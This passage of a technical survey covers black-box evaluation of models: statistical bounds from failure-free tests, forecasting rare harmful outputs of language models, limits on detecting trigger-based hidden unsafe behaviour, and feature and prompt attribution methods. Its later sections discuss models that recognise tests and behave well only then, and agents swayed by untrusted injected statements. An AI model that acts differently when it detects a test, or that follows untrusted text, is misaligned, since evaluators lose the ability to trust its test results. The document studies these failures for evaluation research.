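The 0.05 changes with the confidence level and becomes 0.10 at 90%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests trained control policies, calculates that about 45 failure-free runs are enough to bound the failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. One failure in 1,000 tests raises the 95% upper limit from 0.30% to 0.47%, and getting it back to 0.30% would take about 1,580 tests in total, with no further failures.

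The tests must be independent, and many benchmarks break this condition by rewording a small number of templates. A standard correction divides the number of tests by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 526 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 0.57%. Kaur warns that this correction is approximate and recommends statistically modeling the clusters of prompts that share a template when the clustering matters.

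Kaur also shows how a report can mix up prompts and responses. Anthropic's published description of Claude 2 gave four harmful cases among 328 prompts, a rate with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the company had drawn five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful. The rate per response is the one that matters to users, because they receive responses.

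### How much a clean result should change one's mind

An upper bound doesn't tell an evaluator how strongly to prefer one hypothesis over another. Kaur compares a model that fails at rate $p$ with a safer one that fails at rate $rp$, where $r$ is less than 1. After $n$ clean tests, the odds in favour of the riskier model are multiplied by

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n$$

Suppose the safer model fails half as often as the riskier one ($r = 0.5$) and the evaluator initially thinks the two are equally likely. If the riskier model fails 1% of the time, 520 tests without a failure multiply the odds of the riskier model by 0.073, reducing its probability from 50% to 7%. If it fails 0.1% of the time, the same result multiplies the odds by only 0.77, reducing its probability to 44%. A clean result is weaker evidence about rarer failures because even the riskier model would probably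 have passed.

| Failure rate | Chance of passing 520 tests | Tests needed to reduce that chance to 5% | Tests needed to shift the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The formula also gives the lowest failure rate that a fixed number of tests can address. At most $N$ tests can multiply the odds by $\tau$ or less only if the riskier model's failure rate is at least about $-\ln\tau / [N(1-r)]$. With 100,000 tests and $r = 0.5$, halving the odds requires a rate of at least 0.0014%, or about one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for rarer failures, evaluators should stop enlarging benchmarks and look for other evidence. The 100,000 is an assumption about what evaluators can afford, so the limit depends on the price of a query.

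Kaur finds that a clean run and a run with exactly one failure are equally strong evidence when the riskier model's failure rate is about $\ln(1/r)/[2n(1-r)]$, which is 0.13% for 520 tests. One failure is stronger evidence below this rate, and a clean run is stronger above it, by a factor of 1.4 at a rate of 1%. At 1%, the riskier model should fail about five times in 520 tests, so a single failure also favours the safer model, though less strongly than a clean run does.

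In these formulas, a trial is an independent test, not a query. A tester who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last response, has run one trial. Likewise, 10,000 queries of the Square Attack on one image are one trial on that image.

Such a trial can still provide strong evidence. Suppose a red-teaming campaign, an organised attempt to make a model misbehave, succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no misbehaviour to match this for a failure rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, its failure would raise the odds by a factor of only 1.5. These percentages are invented, and few developers publish real ones. Measuring the success rate against unsafe models requires a reference model known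 to have the flaw.

### Reading a rare response from its score

All of these calculations treat each test as a pass or a failure, but scores can also show how close a passing model came to failing. Suppose a harmful response has a probability of one in a million. Someone who can only sample has to draw about a million responses to expect to see it once, and about three million for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Estimating its probability with a standard error of 10% of its value would take about 100 million draws. If the interface returns the response's score, one query is enough to find that probability.

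For a response of four tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.05, the product is one in a million. The model will almost never write this response by itself, so the interface must be able to score text that the evaluator supplies. If it returns only the top scores for the next token, the evaluator needs four queries, each starting the answer with the tokens before the one being scored, and each token must be among those returned.

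A text's score is the probability that the model produces that exact wording. Because a model can word the same dangerous instructions in many ways, the score of one harmful text is only a lower bound on the probability of harmful behaviour. A very low score for one sentence is therefore weak evidence of safety.

*Importance sampling* addresses this problem by drawing responses from a second model that produces harmful ones more often. The evaluator weights each harmful response by its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the second model, counts each harmless response as zero, and averages over all the draws. A response with probability 0.00002 under the tested model and 0.2 under the second gets a weight of 0.0001. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws. They made their second model by altering the tested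 model's activations, which requires white-box access, but calculating the weights requires only scores. They leave a version without white-box access to future work.

### Forecasting failures that no test has found

A deployed model may receive a million times as many queries as its evaluators sent, and its worst failures may come from queries unlike any they tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use scores to predict how bad the worst query will be. For each test query, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. In most of their experiments, they choose one harmful sentence per topic, or a keyword in it, and compute its probability from the log-probabilities.

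The method then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities:

1. Convert each elicitation probability $p$ to $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which spreads out the very small values.
2. Take the ten highest values of $\psi$, and for each one record the share of test queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line between $\psi$ and the logarithm of that share.
4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$ to predict the worst of $n$ queries.

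The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The line implies that $-\log p$ for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. In base 10, $-\log p$ has fallen from 6 to 4, a reduction of one third. Two more such reductions give 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the harmful response about 1.7% of the time, even though no query in the test exceeded 0.01%.

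Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and the base versions of both. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The typical forecast was therefore useful, but some were so far off that the average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the probabilities.

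They also ran a smaller test in which any response containing a keyword counted as harmful. They had to estimate the probabilities of such responses by repeated sampling, and the average error was much smaller, at 0.17 orders of magnitude. This suggests that the regularity is not limited to fixed sentences, although a keyword is a crude sign that a response contains useful instructions.

The forecasts depend on three assumptions. First, the ten highest values must already lie in the part of the distribution where the line is straight. Second, the measured probability must track the behaviour that matters. Angell and colleagues criticise the use of a fixed sentence because it may not meet this assumption. Third, future queries must come from the same population as the test queries. The forecasts also depend on which queries were sampled, since a different sample would give a different line.

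The last assumption can fail when a request's wording changes slightly. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. They estimated that Phi-4 would respond harmfully to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes less than once in a million times, but 19% of the time to the worst of 25 rewordings. A test set with only one version of each request can therefore miss nearly all of the risk.

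### What no practical number of queries can rule out

A forecast based on test results can be wrong even if the evaluator has tested all but one of a model's finite set of inputs, because another model could give identical responses to every tested input and fail on the last. Certainty therefore requires testing every input or proving something about the model's structure. Testing every input is rarely possible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ ten-token prompts.

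Knowing a model's structure can let an evaluator replace many queries with one. In the example classifier's formula, the score for A never rises when $x_1$ falls or $x_2$ rises. A single query at (0.4, 0.4), where the label is still A, therefore proves that no change within a budget of 0.1 can flip the label at (0.5, 0.3). An evaluator who saw only scores could make the same query but would not know that it covered every other point within the budget.

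Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how much a partial search misses. They planted secrets in language models and tested each model on every prompt in a set of 4,096. In 30 cases, at least one prompt made the model reveal its secret. A random sample of 256 prompts would be expected to miss every leak in 41% of those cases. When only one of the 4,096 prompts leaks, a sample of that size misses it 94% of the time.

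Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives limits for a model that behaves safely except on certain inputs, which act as a trigger. If a trigger appears in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of test queries, the chance of meeting none in $m$ independent queries is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-m\varepsilon}$. To reduce the chance of missing it to $\eta$, an evaluator needs about

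$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

queries. For a trigger met once in 100,000 queries, 95% detection takes $\ln(20)/0.00001$, or about 300,000 queries. After 10,000 queries, the evaluator has a 90% chance of having seen nothing unusual, and after 100,000 the chance is still 37%.

The calculation assumes that the failure is obvious whenever the trigger appears. If the model misbehaves only half the time on triggered inputs, an evaluator who reads only text needs twice as many queries. An evaluator who can read the score of the harmful response could notice the change at the first triggered input, even if the model doesn't produce that response, but would still have to wait for a triggered input to come up.

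A rare trigger in testing may be common in use. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner lives where it snows constantly. Let $\delta$ be the share of triggered inputs in deployment and $L$ the extra harm they cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. For evaluators who sample queries at random, no method of estimating the deployment risk can guarantee an average error below

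$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, $\delta = 0.5$, $L = 1$ and 10,000 queries, this is 0.11. A safe model and a model with a risk of 0.5 would usually produce identical test results, so any estimate must be far off for at least one of them.

Evaluators can also choose each query in light of earlier responses. Srivastava addresses this by scattering triggers at random among all inputs, so every new query has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of hitting one, however the evaluator chooses it. The chance of any hit in $m$ queries is then at most $m\varepsilon$, or 10% for 10,000 queries. But on average these triggers are just as rare in deployment as in testing, and the guaranteed error falls to about two in a million. The theorem therefore does not show that a skilful search would miss a large risk. Stronger results show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions,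 some models can have unsafe behaviour that no efficient test of inputs and outputs can detect.

All of these results concern worst cases. Srivastava assumes that the safe and unsafe models respond identically, and so have identical scores, on every input without the trigger. A trained model may not meet this assumption. If its score for a harmful response rises as inputs come to resemble the trigger, an evaluator can follow that score as an attack follows the margin. Nobody has shown whether real models generally behave this way, so the bounds limit what a failure-free test can guarantee but don't predict how often such a test will mislead evaluators.

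### From the test to deployment

The bound of 0.3% from 1,000 failure-free tests doesn't limit the failure rate in deployment unless we know something about how the deployment inputs relate to the test inputs. For example, if no kind of input is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the test, the failure rate in deployment is at most ten times as high, and the bound becomes 3%. No such limit exists if deployment includes a kind of input that was absent from the test.

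Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. But the real messages came mostly from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent actual attackers' requests. Attackers also change their methods after seeing how a model responds.

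If a model recognises tests, its test results are not reliable evidence of how it will behave in deployment, even when the inputs look representative. Suppose a model passes all 1,000 tests, but recognises 90% of them as tests and always behaves well on those. Only the other 100 show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on its failure rate in deployment, instead of 0.3%. If it recognises all 1,000, the results give no bound on that rate, and adding more recognisable tests would not change this.

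Scores do not solve this problem, because a model that adjusts its responses during a test also adjusts the scores behind them. A forecast from those scores would predict only how the model behaves in a much larger test. The same problem affects the reference models that Kaur recommends for measuring a test campaign's strength. A campaign may expose a flaw nine times in ten in a reference model that does not adjust its responses, and still miss the flaw in a model that detects the campaign and does.

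Jones and colleagues also suggest applying their method to live traffic. Real queries come from the population of interest, and there is no test for the model to detect. The evaluator could track the highest elicitation probability as it rises and estimate how long the deployment can continue at low risk. But this evidence arrives only after release, when a failure may already have reached a user.

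## Explaining a prediction by changing the input

When a test produces a wrong or surprising answer, the evaluator usually wants to know which part of the input led to it. With score access, they can find out by repeatedly changing parts of the input and recording how the score changes. The result is often a list of *attributions*, numbers that measure how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction.

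*Explaining by Removing* (2020) puts many of these methods into one framework. They all remove part of an input, but most models can't run on an incomplete input. An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, for example, and a loan model needs a number in every column. The evaluator therefore replaces the removed part with a value such as grey, zero or the dataset average. The input that supplies these replacement values is the *baseline*, and the attributions depend on which baseline is used.

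### Covering one part at a time

*Occlusion* removes one part, puts it back and removes the next. The attribution of part $i$ is the fall in the score:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with part } i \text{ replaced})$$

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) moved a grey square across photographs and watched the classifier's output, to learn whether the model was recognising the object or relying on its surroundings. This takes one query for the original image and one for each position of the square. A 64 × 64 pixel square moved 8 pixels at a time across a 224 × 224 pixel image has 21 × 21 = 441 positions, which makes 442 queries in total.

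The evaluator chooses the size of the square. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compared squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found that 35 pixels gave a good balance between a sharp map and a smooth one. Covering some parts of the image raised the score, possibly because the square hid evidence for another class.

For the example classifier at (0.5, 0.3), setting each input to zero in turn gives attributions of 0.343 for $x_1$ and −0.049 for $x_2$. The second is negative because setting $x_2$ to zero raises the score for A.

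Occlusion measures how the score changes when one part of the input is removed and the rest is kept, so it can miss parts that duplicate each other. Suppose a loan model gives an applicant a score of 0.9 if either a payslip or a tax return proves their income, and 0.1 if neither does. If an applicant submits both, removing just one leaves the score at 0.9, so each document gets an attribution of zero. Removing both would lower the score to 0.1, and the applicant would be refused.

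### Random masks

To detect duplicates, the evaluator has to remove several parts at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do this with random masks. Each mask $M$ has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and multiplying the image by the mask dims some regions and leaves others visible. After $N$ queries, the importance of pixel $\lambda$ is

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\, N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

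where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value. If the masks contain only zeros and ones, this estimates the average score when the pixel is visible.

Masking each pixel independently would cover the image in speckles, which can change the score by themselves. Petsiuk and colleagues instead draw a random grid of 7 × 7 cells, enlarge it smoothly and shift it by a random amount. They used 4,000 masks per image for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. The latter is about 18 times as many queries as the 441 positions of the sliding square. In one photograph of several sheep, ResNet-50 also detected a cow. The maps for the two classes showed that it had recognised only the white sheep as sheep and mistaken the black one for a cow.

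The example classifier has only two inputs, so four queries cover every mask:

| Inputs kept | Input sent | Score for A |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.769 |
| $x_1$ only | (0.5, 0) | 0.818 |
| $x_2$ only | (0, 0.3) | 0.426 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0.500 |

The RISE value of $x_1$ is the average of 0.769 and 0.818, or 0.793. For $x_2$ it is the average of 0.769 and 0.426, or 0.597. Both are positive even though $x_2$ counts against A, because a RISE value is an average score and not a contribution. The RISE value of $x_2$ is below 0.628, the average score over all four masks.

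### A weighted linear fit

LIME, short for *local interpretable model-agnostic explanations*, uses the same kind of data to fit a simple model that imitates the black box near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe each altered input by a list $z'$ of ones and zeros, where 1 means that a part is present. They then choose the linear model $g(z') = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z'_i$ that minimises

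$$\sum_{z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $z$ is the altered input itself, $D$ is its distance from the original, and the weight $\pi_x$ makes close inputs count more than distant ones. The weights $w_i$ are the attributions, and the term $\Omega$ limits how many of them may be nonzero so that a person can read the result.

The evaluator chooses the parts, their replacements, the distance, the width $\sigma$ and the number of samples. To show the effect of the width, we fit LIME to the four scores above, measuring distance between the lists of ones and zeros and leaving out $\Omega$. With $\sigma = 1$, the attributions are 0.336 and −0.056. A very small width gives 0.343 and −0.049, the same as occlusion, because inputs with both parts removed get almost no weight. A very large width gives 0.330 and −0.062.

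Ribeiro and colleagues report timings with 5,000 samples per explanation, while the comparison by Petsiuk and colleagues used 1,000. LIME divides an image into patches of similar colour and treats each patch as one part, so the number of queries does not have to grow with the number of pixels. The choice of parts also limits what the method can find. If a model classifies a photograph as "retro" because of its sepia tone, a list of patches cannot express that reason.

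In one of the paper's examples, a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of test messages. LIME traced one of its predictions to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The test messages had the same pattern, so the high test accuracy did not reveal the problem.

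### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. For a prediction, the members are the input's features and the winnings are the change in score from the baseline to the actual input. Let $v(S)$ be the score when only the features in the set $S$ have their actual values. With $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

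where $N$ is the set of all features. The formula has a simple reading. Start at the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one by one, and record how much the score changes at each step. The Shapley value of a feature is its average change over all possible orders.

The example classifier has two orders. From the baseline (0, 0), switching $x_1$ first raises the score from 0.500 to 0.818, a change of +0.318, and switching $x_2$ then lowers it to 0.769, a change of −0.049. In the other order, $x_2$ changes the score by −0.074 and $x_1$ by +0.343. The averages are

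$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.318 + 0.343) = +0.330, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.074 - 0.049) = -0.062$$

The Shapley values sum, apart from rounding, to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, 0.769 − 0.500 = 0.269. The occlusion attributions sum to 0.294, and the LIME attributions with $\sigma = 1$ sum to 0.280. In the loan example, each document gets a Shapley value of 0.4, so the method credits both duplicates.

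Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the name SHAP to Shapley values used in this way. They proved that these are the only additive attributions with three properties: they sum to the difference just described, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. The proof takes $v$ as given, so it does not determine which baseline an evaluator should use.

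Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide up the output of simple models. In one model, a patient with both fever and cough gets a sickness score of 2, a patient with only one symptom gets 5, and a patient with neither gets 0. Occlusion assigns −3 to each symptom, because removing either one raises the score from 2 to 5. The Shapley value of each is (5 − 3)/2 = 1. People's answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with the other methods tested. An explanation that matches intuition may be easier to understand, but the match doesn't show which of the two questions an evaluator needs answered.

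The exact calculation needs a score for every subset of the features, or $2^d$ queries. Ten features take 1,024 queries and twenty take more than a million. To use fewer queries, the evaluator can draw random orders of the features and average the changes in score. Each order takes $d - 1$ new queries, and two more queries cover the endpoints that all orders share. With twenty features, 100 orders take 1,902 queries.

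Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP gets more from each query by fitting a linear model, as LIME does, with a different weight for each subset:

$$\pi(z') = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)}$$

Here $|z'|$ is the number of features present. With four features, each subset of one or three features gets a weight of 0.25, and each subset of two gets 0.125. The weight is infinite when all features are present or all are absent, so the fit must match those two scores exactly. If the fit includes every subset, it returns the exact Shapley values. In practice the evaluator samples subsets, sometimes many of them. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain a classifier of handwritten digits.

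### What the baseline decides

If the baseline is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the score starts at 0.953. Switching $x_1$ from 1 to 0.5 lowers it by 0.135 if $x_1$ goes first and by 0.169 if it goes second. The same calculation for $x_2$ gives falls of 0.016 and 0.049. The attributions are now

$$\phi_1 = -0.152, \qquad \phi_2 = -0.032$$

and they sum to 0.769 − 0.953. The attribution of $x_1$ has changed from positive to negative, although the model, the input and the prediction are the same as before.

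The first calculation compares the score of 0.769 with a score of 0.500, and part of the difference comes from $x_1$ being 0.5 instead of 0. The second compares it with a score of 0.953, and part of that difference comes from $x_1$ being 0.5 instead of 1. If $x_1$ were income, it would help this applicant compared with someone who earns nothing and hurt them compared with someone who earns twice as much. The statement "income raised the score" is therefore incomplete unless the evaluator names the comparison.

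Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the same point with the product of two inputs and conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind an attribution. A good baseline is usually the case the reader has in mind. For example, a rejected applicant may want a comparison with accepted applicants, while a bank's statistician may prefer the average customer.

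The attribution of $x_2$ also changed, from −0.062 to −0.032, even though its baseline value was zero both times. The sigmoid is flatter near 1, so the same change in $x_2$ has less effect there. Explaining the logit instead of the score removes this difference. The attribution of $x_2$ is then −0.3 with both baselines, while that of $x_1$ is 1.5 with the first and −1.5 with the second. An evaluator should therefore also report whether the attributions divide up a score, a logit or a log-probability.

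The evaluator can average the results over many rows of a dataset instead of using one baseline. This avoids relying on a single unusual case but multiplies the number of queries. With 100 rows, the 1,902 queries above become about 190,000.

Replacing features independently can also create inputs that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Defining $v(S)$ as the average score among cases that share the known values keeps the inputs realistic but changes what the attributions mean. Suppose $x_2$ is always 0.6 times $x_1$ in the data, and the average score is 0.6. Either input then determines the other, so $v$ is 0.769 for $x_1$ alone, for $x_2$ alone and for both, and each input gets an attribution of 0.084. The attribution of $x_2$ is positive because its value helps predict the score, even though raising $x_2$ alone always lowers the model's score for A.

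### Curves for one feature

The methods so far explain a single prediction. A *partial dependence plot* shows how the average score changes as one feature takes different values. For each value $t$ of feature $j$, the evaluator puts $t$ into all $n$ rows of a dataset, leaves the other features alone and averages the scores:

$$\text{PD}_j(t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} f\bigl(t,\, x^{(i)}_{-j}\bigr)$$

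Here $x^{(i)}_{-j}$ stands for the other features in row $i$. An *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) plot shows a separate curve for each row instead of averaging them. Both plots use the same scores, so with 200 rows and 20 values of $t$, they require 4,000 queries in total. The evaluator chooses the rows and the range of $t$.

As $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1, the example classifier's score rises from 0.426 to 0.937 for the row (0.5, 0.3) and from 0.269 to 0.881 for the row (0.2, 1.0). The partial dependence, which is the average of these two scores, rises from 0.347 to 0.909. It represents both rows fairly well here because their curves have similar shapes.

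When the curves differ, averaging can hide an effect completely. In *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, Hansen and Loftus (2023) simulated a hiring process in which the chance of an interview rose with age for one gender and fell with age for the other. Suppose a model learns this pattern, and its scores rise from 0.4 to 0.6 for one gender and fall from 0.6 to 0.4 for the other. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, the partial dependence on age is flat at 0.5. The ICE curves would show one group rising and another falling, and a separate plot for each gender would show that the groups differ by gender.

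The plots can also miss discrimination based on a feature that the model never receives. One of the simulated models used only work experience, which depended on age and gender. An evaluator can't plot that model's dependence on gender, because gender isn't one of its inputs. The choice of dataset can also make a plot misleading. In the simulation, 63% of one gender applied for jobs but only 23% of the other, so a plot based on applicants described a different population from one based on all job seekers. Hansen and Loftus question whether high-stakes audits can rely on such methods at all without information about how the data arose. Their examples support asking for that information, but an ICE plot still correctly describes how the model responds to the inputs the evaluator sent.

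### The smallest change that alters the answer

A *counterfactual explanation* gives a changed input that would have received a different answer, for example "the bank would have approved the loan if your income had been £3,000 higher". The usual aim is to find the closest such input:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to the model giving } x' \text{ the desired class}$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance. For the example classifier, the label changes to B where $3x_1$ falls below $x_2$. Starting from (0.5, 0.3), the evaluator can get there by lowering $x_1$ alone by just over 0.4, or by raising $x_2$ alone by just over 1.2. If both may change, the nearest point by ordinary straight-line distance is (0.14, 0.42). If the distance is the larger of the two changes, it is (0.2, 0.6). All four explanations are correct, so the evaluator has to decide which changes count as small.

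Searching for a counterfactual is almost the same as searching for an attack, and an evaluator can use the same methods, including gradient estimates. But a counterfactual is useful only if a person can understand it and, in many cases, act on it, whereas an attack on an image can succeed with an invisible pattern of pixel changes. An applicant can pay off a debt but can't become younger, so the evaluator may have to hold some features fixed and let others change in only one direction.

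The number of queries needed ranges from a handful to the tens of thousands that some attacks use. For one feature, repeatedly halving the search interval is enough. Finding a boundary between $x_1 = 0$ and $x_1 = 0.5$ to within 0.001 takes nine halvings. If the label changes more than once in that interval, halving finds a boundary but perhaps not the nearest one.

### What labels leave out

A counterfactual found by halving needs no scores, because the evaluator only has to see whether the label has changed. The attribution methods lose much more. The table gives the results for the example classifier when the evaluator sees only the label and counts A as 1 and B as 0:

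| Method | With scores: $x_1$, $x_2$ | With labels: $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with zeros | 0.343, −0.049 | 1, 0 |
| RISE with zeros | 0.793, 0.597 | 1, 0.5 |
| Shapley values, baseline (1, 0) | −0.152, −0.032 | 0, 0 |

Occlusion with labels still identifies $x_1$ as important, but it no longer shows that $x_2$ has any effect. The Shapley values are both zero because all four queries return A. With the baseline (0, 0) instead, they depend on how the service breaks the tie at that point. If it returns B, the attributions for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and 0, and if it returns A, they are 0.5 and −0.5.

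Ribeiro and colleagues allow LIME to use a yes-or-no label in place of a probability. But if every sample lies within 0.1 of (0.5, 0.3), every label is A and all the weights are zero. The evaluator then has to make larger changes until some labels flip, so the result describes a wider region of inputs.

### Removing parts of a prompt

With a language model, the parts are words, sentences or documents in the prompt, and the evaluator measures the log-probability of a fixed answer. If removing a sentence lowers the answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the answer's log-probability falls by 1.39, and this drop is the sentence's attribution. Removing each part in turn is called *leave-one-out* attribution and is the equivalent of occlusion. It takes one query for each part and one for the full prompt, if the interface can score a whole answer in one query.

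The equivalent of LIME is ContextCite, a method that Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed to find which sentences in a prompt led to a response. It works as follows:

1. Generate a response to the full prompt and keep its text fixed.
2. Delete a random subset of the sentences, so that each has an even chance of staying, and compute the probability $p$ of the original response.
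3. Convert this probability to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit and therefore suits a linear model better.
4. Repeat for several subsets, then fit a linear model that pushes the weights of most sentences to zero.

The remaining weights are the attributions. In one example, the prompt contained 98 sentences and the method used 32 subsets, about a third of the queries that leave-one-out would need. Using so few subsets works when only a few sentences affect the response, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found to be common. In this example, two sentences explained most of the variation.

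A linear fit can't represent the effect of words that work only in combination, such as "not" and "good". *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites a method that finds combinations of up to five parts but needs about 20,000 queries for a prompt with 100 parts. The paper's own method trains decision trees to predict the model's output from the masks, then extracts the combinations from them. It needed about a tenth as many queries for equally accurate explanations. The method in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) can estimate all the leave-one-out values without needing more model runs for longer prompts. However, it requires more than score access because it uses gradients and partial masking inside the model.

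Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, used log-probabilities to study whether AI agents act on information they should ignore. They wrote or adapted 450 tasks in which an agent had to choose its next action, such as sending an email. Each prompt contained eight removable pieces of information, some from the user or a trusted record and others from old notes or untrusted text. The team scored the correct tool and two of its settings with all 256 subsets of the eight pieces. For a target text with token probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_m$, the score was the sum of the tokens' log-odds:

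$$\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log \frac{q_t}{1 - q_t}$$

In a separate comparison, they added a statement that contradicted the correct choice and changed only the line describing its source. The statement lowered the score by 2.08 when the source was described as trusted and by 1.10 when it was described as untrusted. The description of the source therefore affected the four models' scores, but the untrusted statement still lowered them when it should have had no effect.

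The agents' actions were much less informative. Across five models, changing the source from trusted to untrusted altered the chosen tool or setting in only 5.4% of cases with a contradictory statement. An evaluator who saw only the actions would have seen no effect in the other 94.6%, even though the scores often changed.

An input's influence can stay hidden until other information is removed. In one task, the user had authorised two bags on a flight, but an old note recorded a preference for four. Qwen3-4B chose two. When the team removed the user's authorisation, the model chose four, and when they also removed the note, it chose two again. Leave-one-out on the model's actions would have missed the note's influence, because removing only the note leaves the answer at two.

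After removing one piece of valid information, Liao and colleagues tried to predict whether deleting the contradictory pieces would also change the action. The size of the change in score predicted this better, with an AUC of 0.849, than a more elaborate measure based on Shapley values, which had an AUC of 0.813. Using both raised the AUC to 0.868.

This kind of study needs the probability of a text the evaluator has chosen, so Liao and colleagues used open-weight models. An evaluator who has only the output text can count how often sampled answers change. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) did this with an arithmetic problem about a jigsaw puzzle. All five answers to the full prompt were 1. After the puzzle's size and the players' speeds were removed, one of five answers changed to 2. The 95% Wilson interval for this 20% rate runs from 4% to 62%, so such a small sample can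 identify only large effects.

*llmSHAP* (2025) points out that sampling also weakens the guarantees of Shapley values. If the evaluator draws a new answer each time the calculation needs $v(S)$, the changes along an order may not add up to the total difference. Storing one result for each subset makes them add up again, but a segment with no effect can still get a nonzero attribution by chance. Using the log-probability of a fixed answer avoids most of this noise. But if the model writes reasoning first, the evaluator has to generate new reasoning for each altered prompt, because the old reasoning may repeat the removed information.

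A low attribution for a sentence can mean that the sentence is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tests four methods, including ContextCite, on three open models before and after training them on some of the texts in the prompts. Agreement between the segment rankings before and after training was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. The paper also adapts the methods to tell which segments came from the training texts. The best result was 52% correct, and guessing would give 50%. Prompt attribution therefore measures how much the answer depends on having the text in the prompt, so a document that fully supports an answer can still get an attribution near zero.

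## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes an explanation of a prediction as *faithful* if it accurately reflects the model's logic. An evaluator with only scores can test whether the explanation correctly describes how the score responds to changes in the input. That test does not cover the internal steps behind the response.

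An explanation can be plausible to a reader, faithful to the model or true about the world, and it can have any one of these properties without the others. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) mentions a neural network that was supposed to detect hip fractures in X-rays but relied on the type of scanner. A heat map centred on the broken bone would have satisfied a doctor but been false of the network. An explanation that gave the scanner a high attribution would have been faithful, although a doctor might have taken it for a mistake. It would also have been useless as an account of what causes fractures, since scanners don't cause them.

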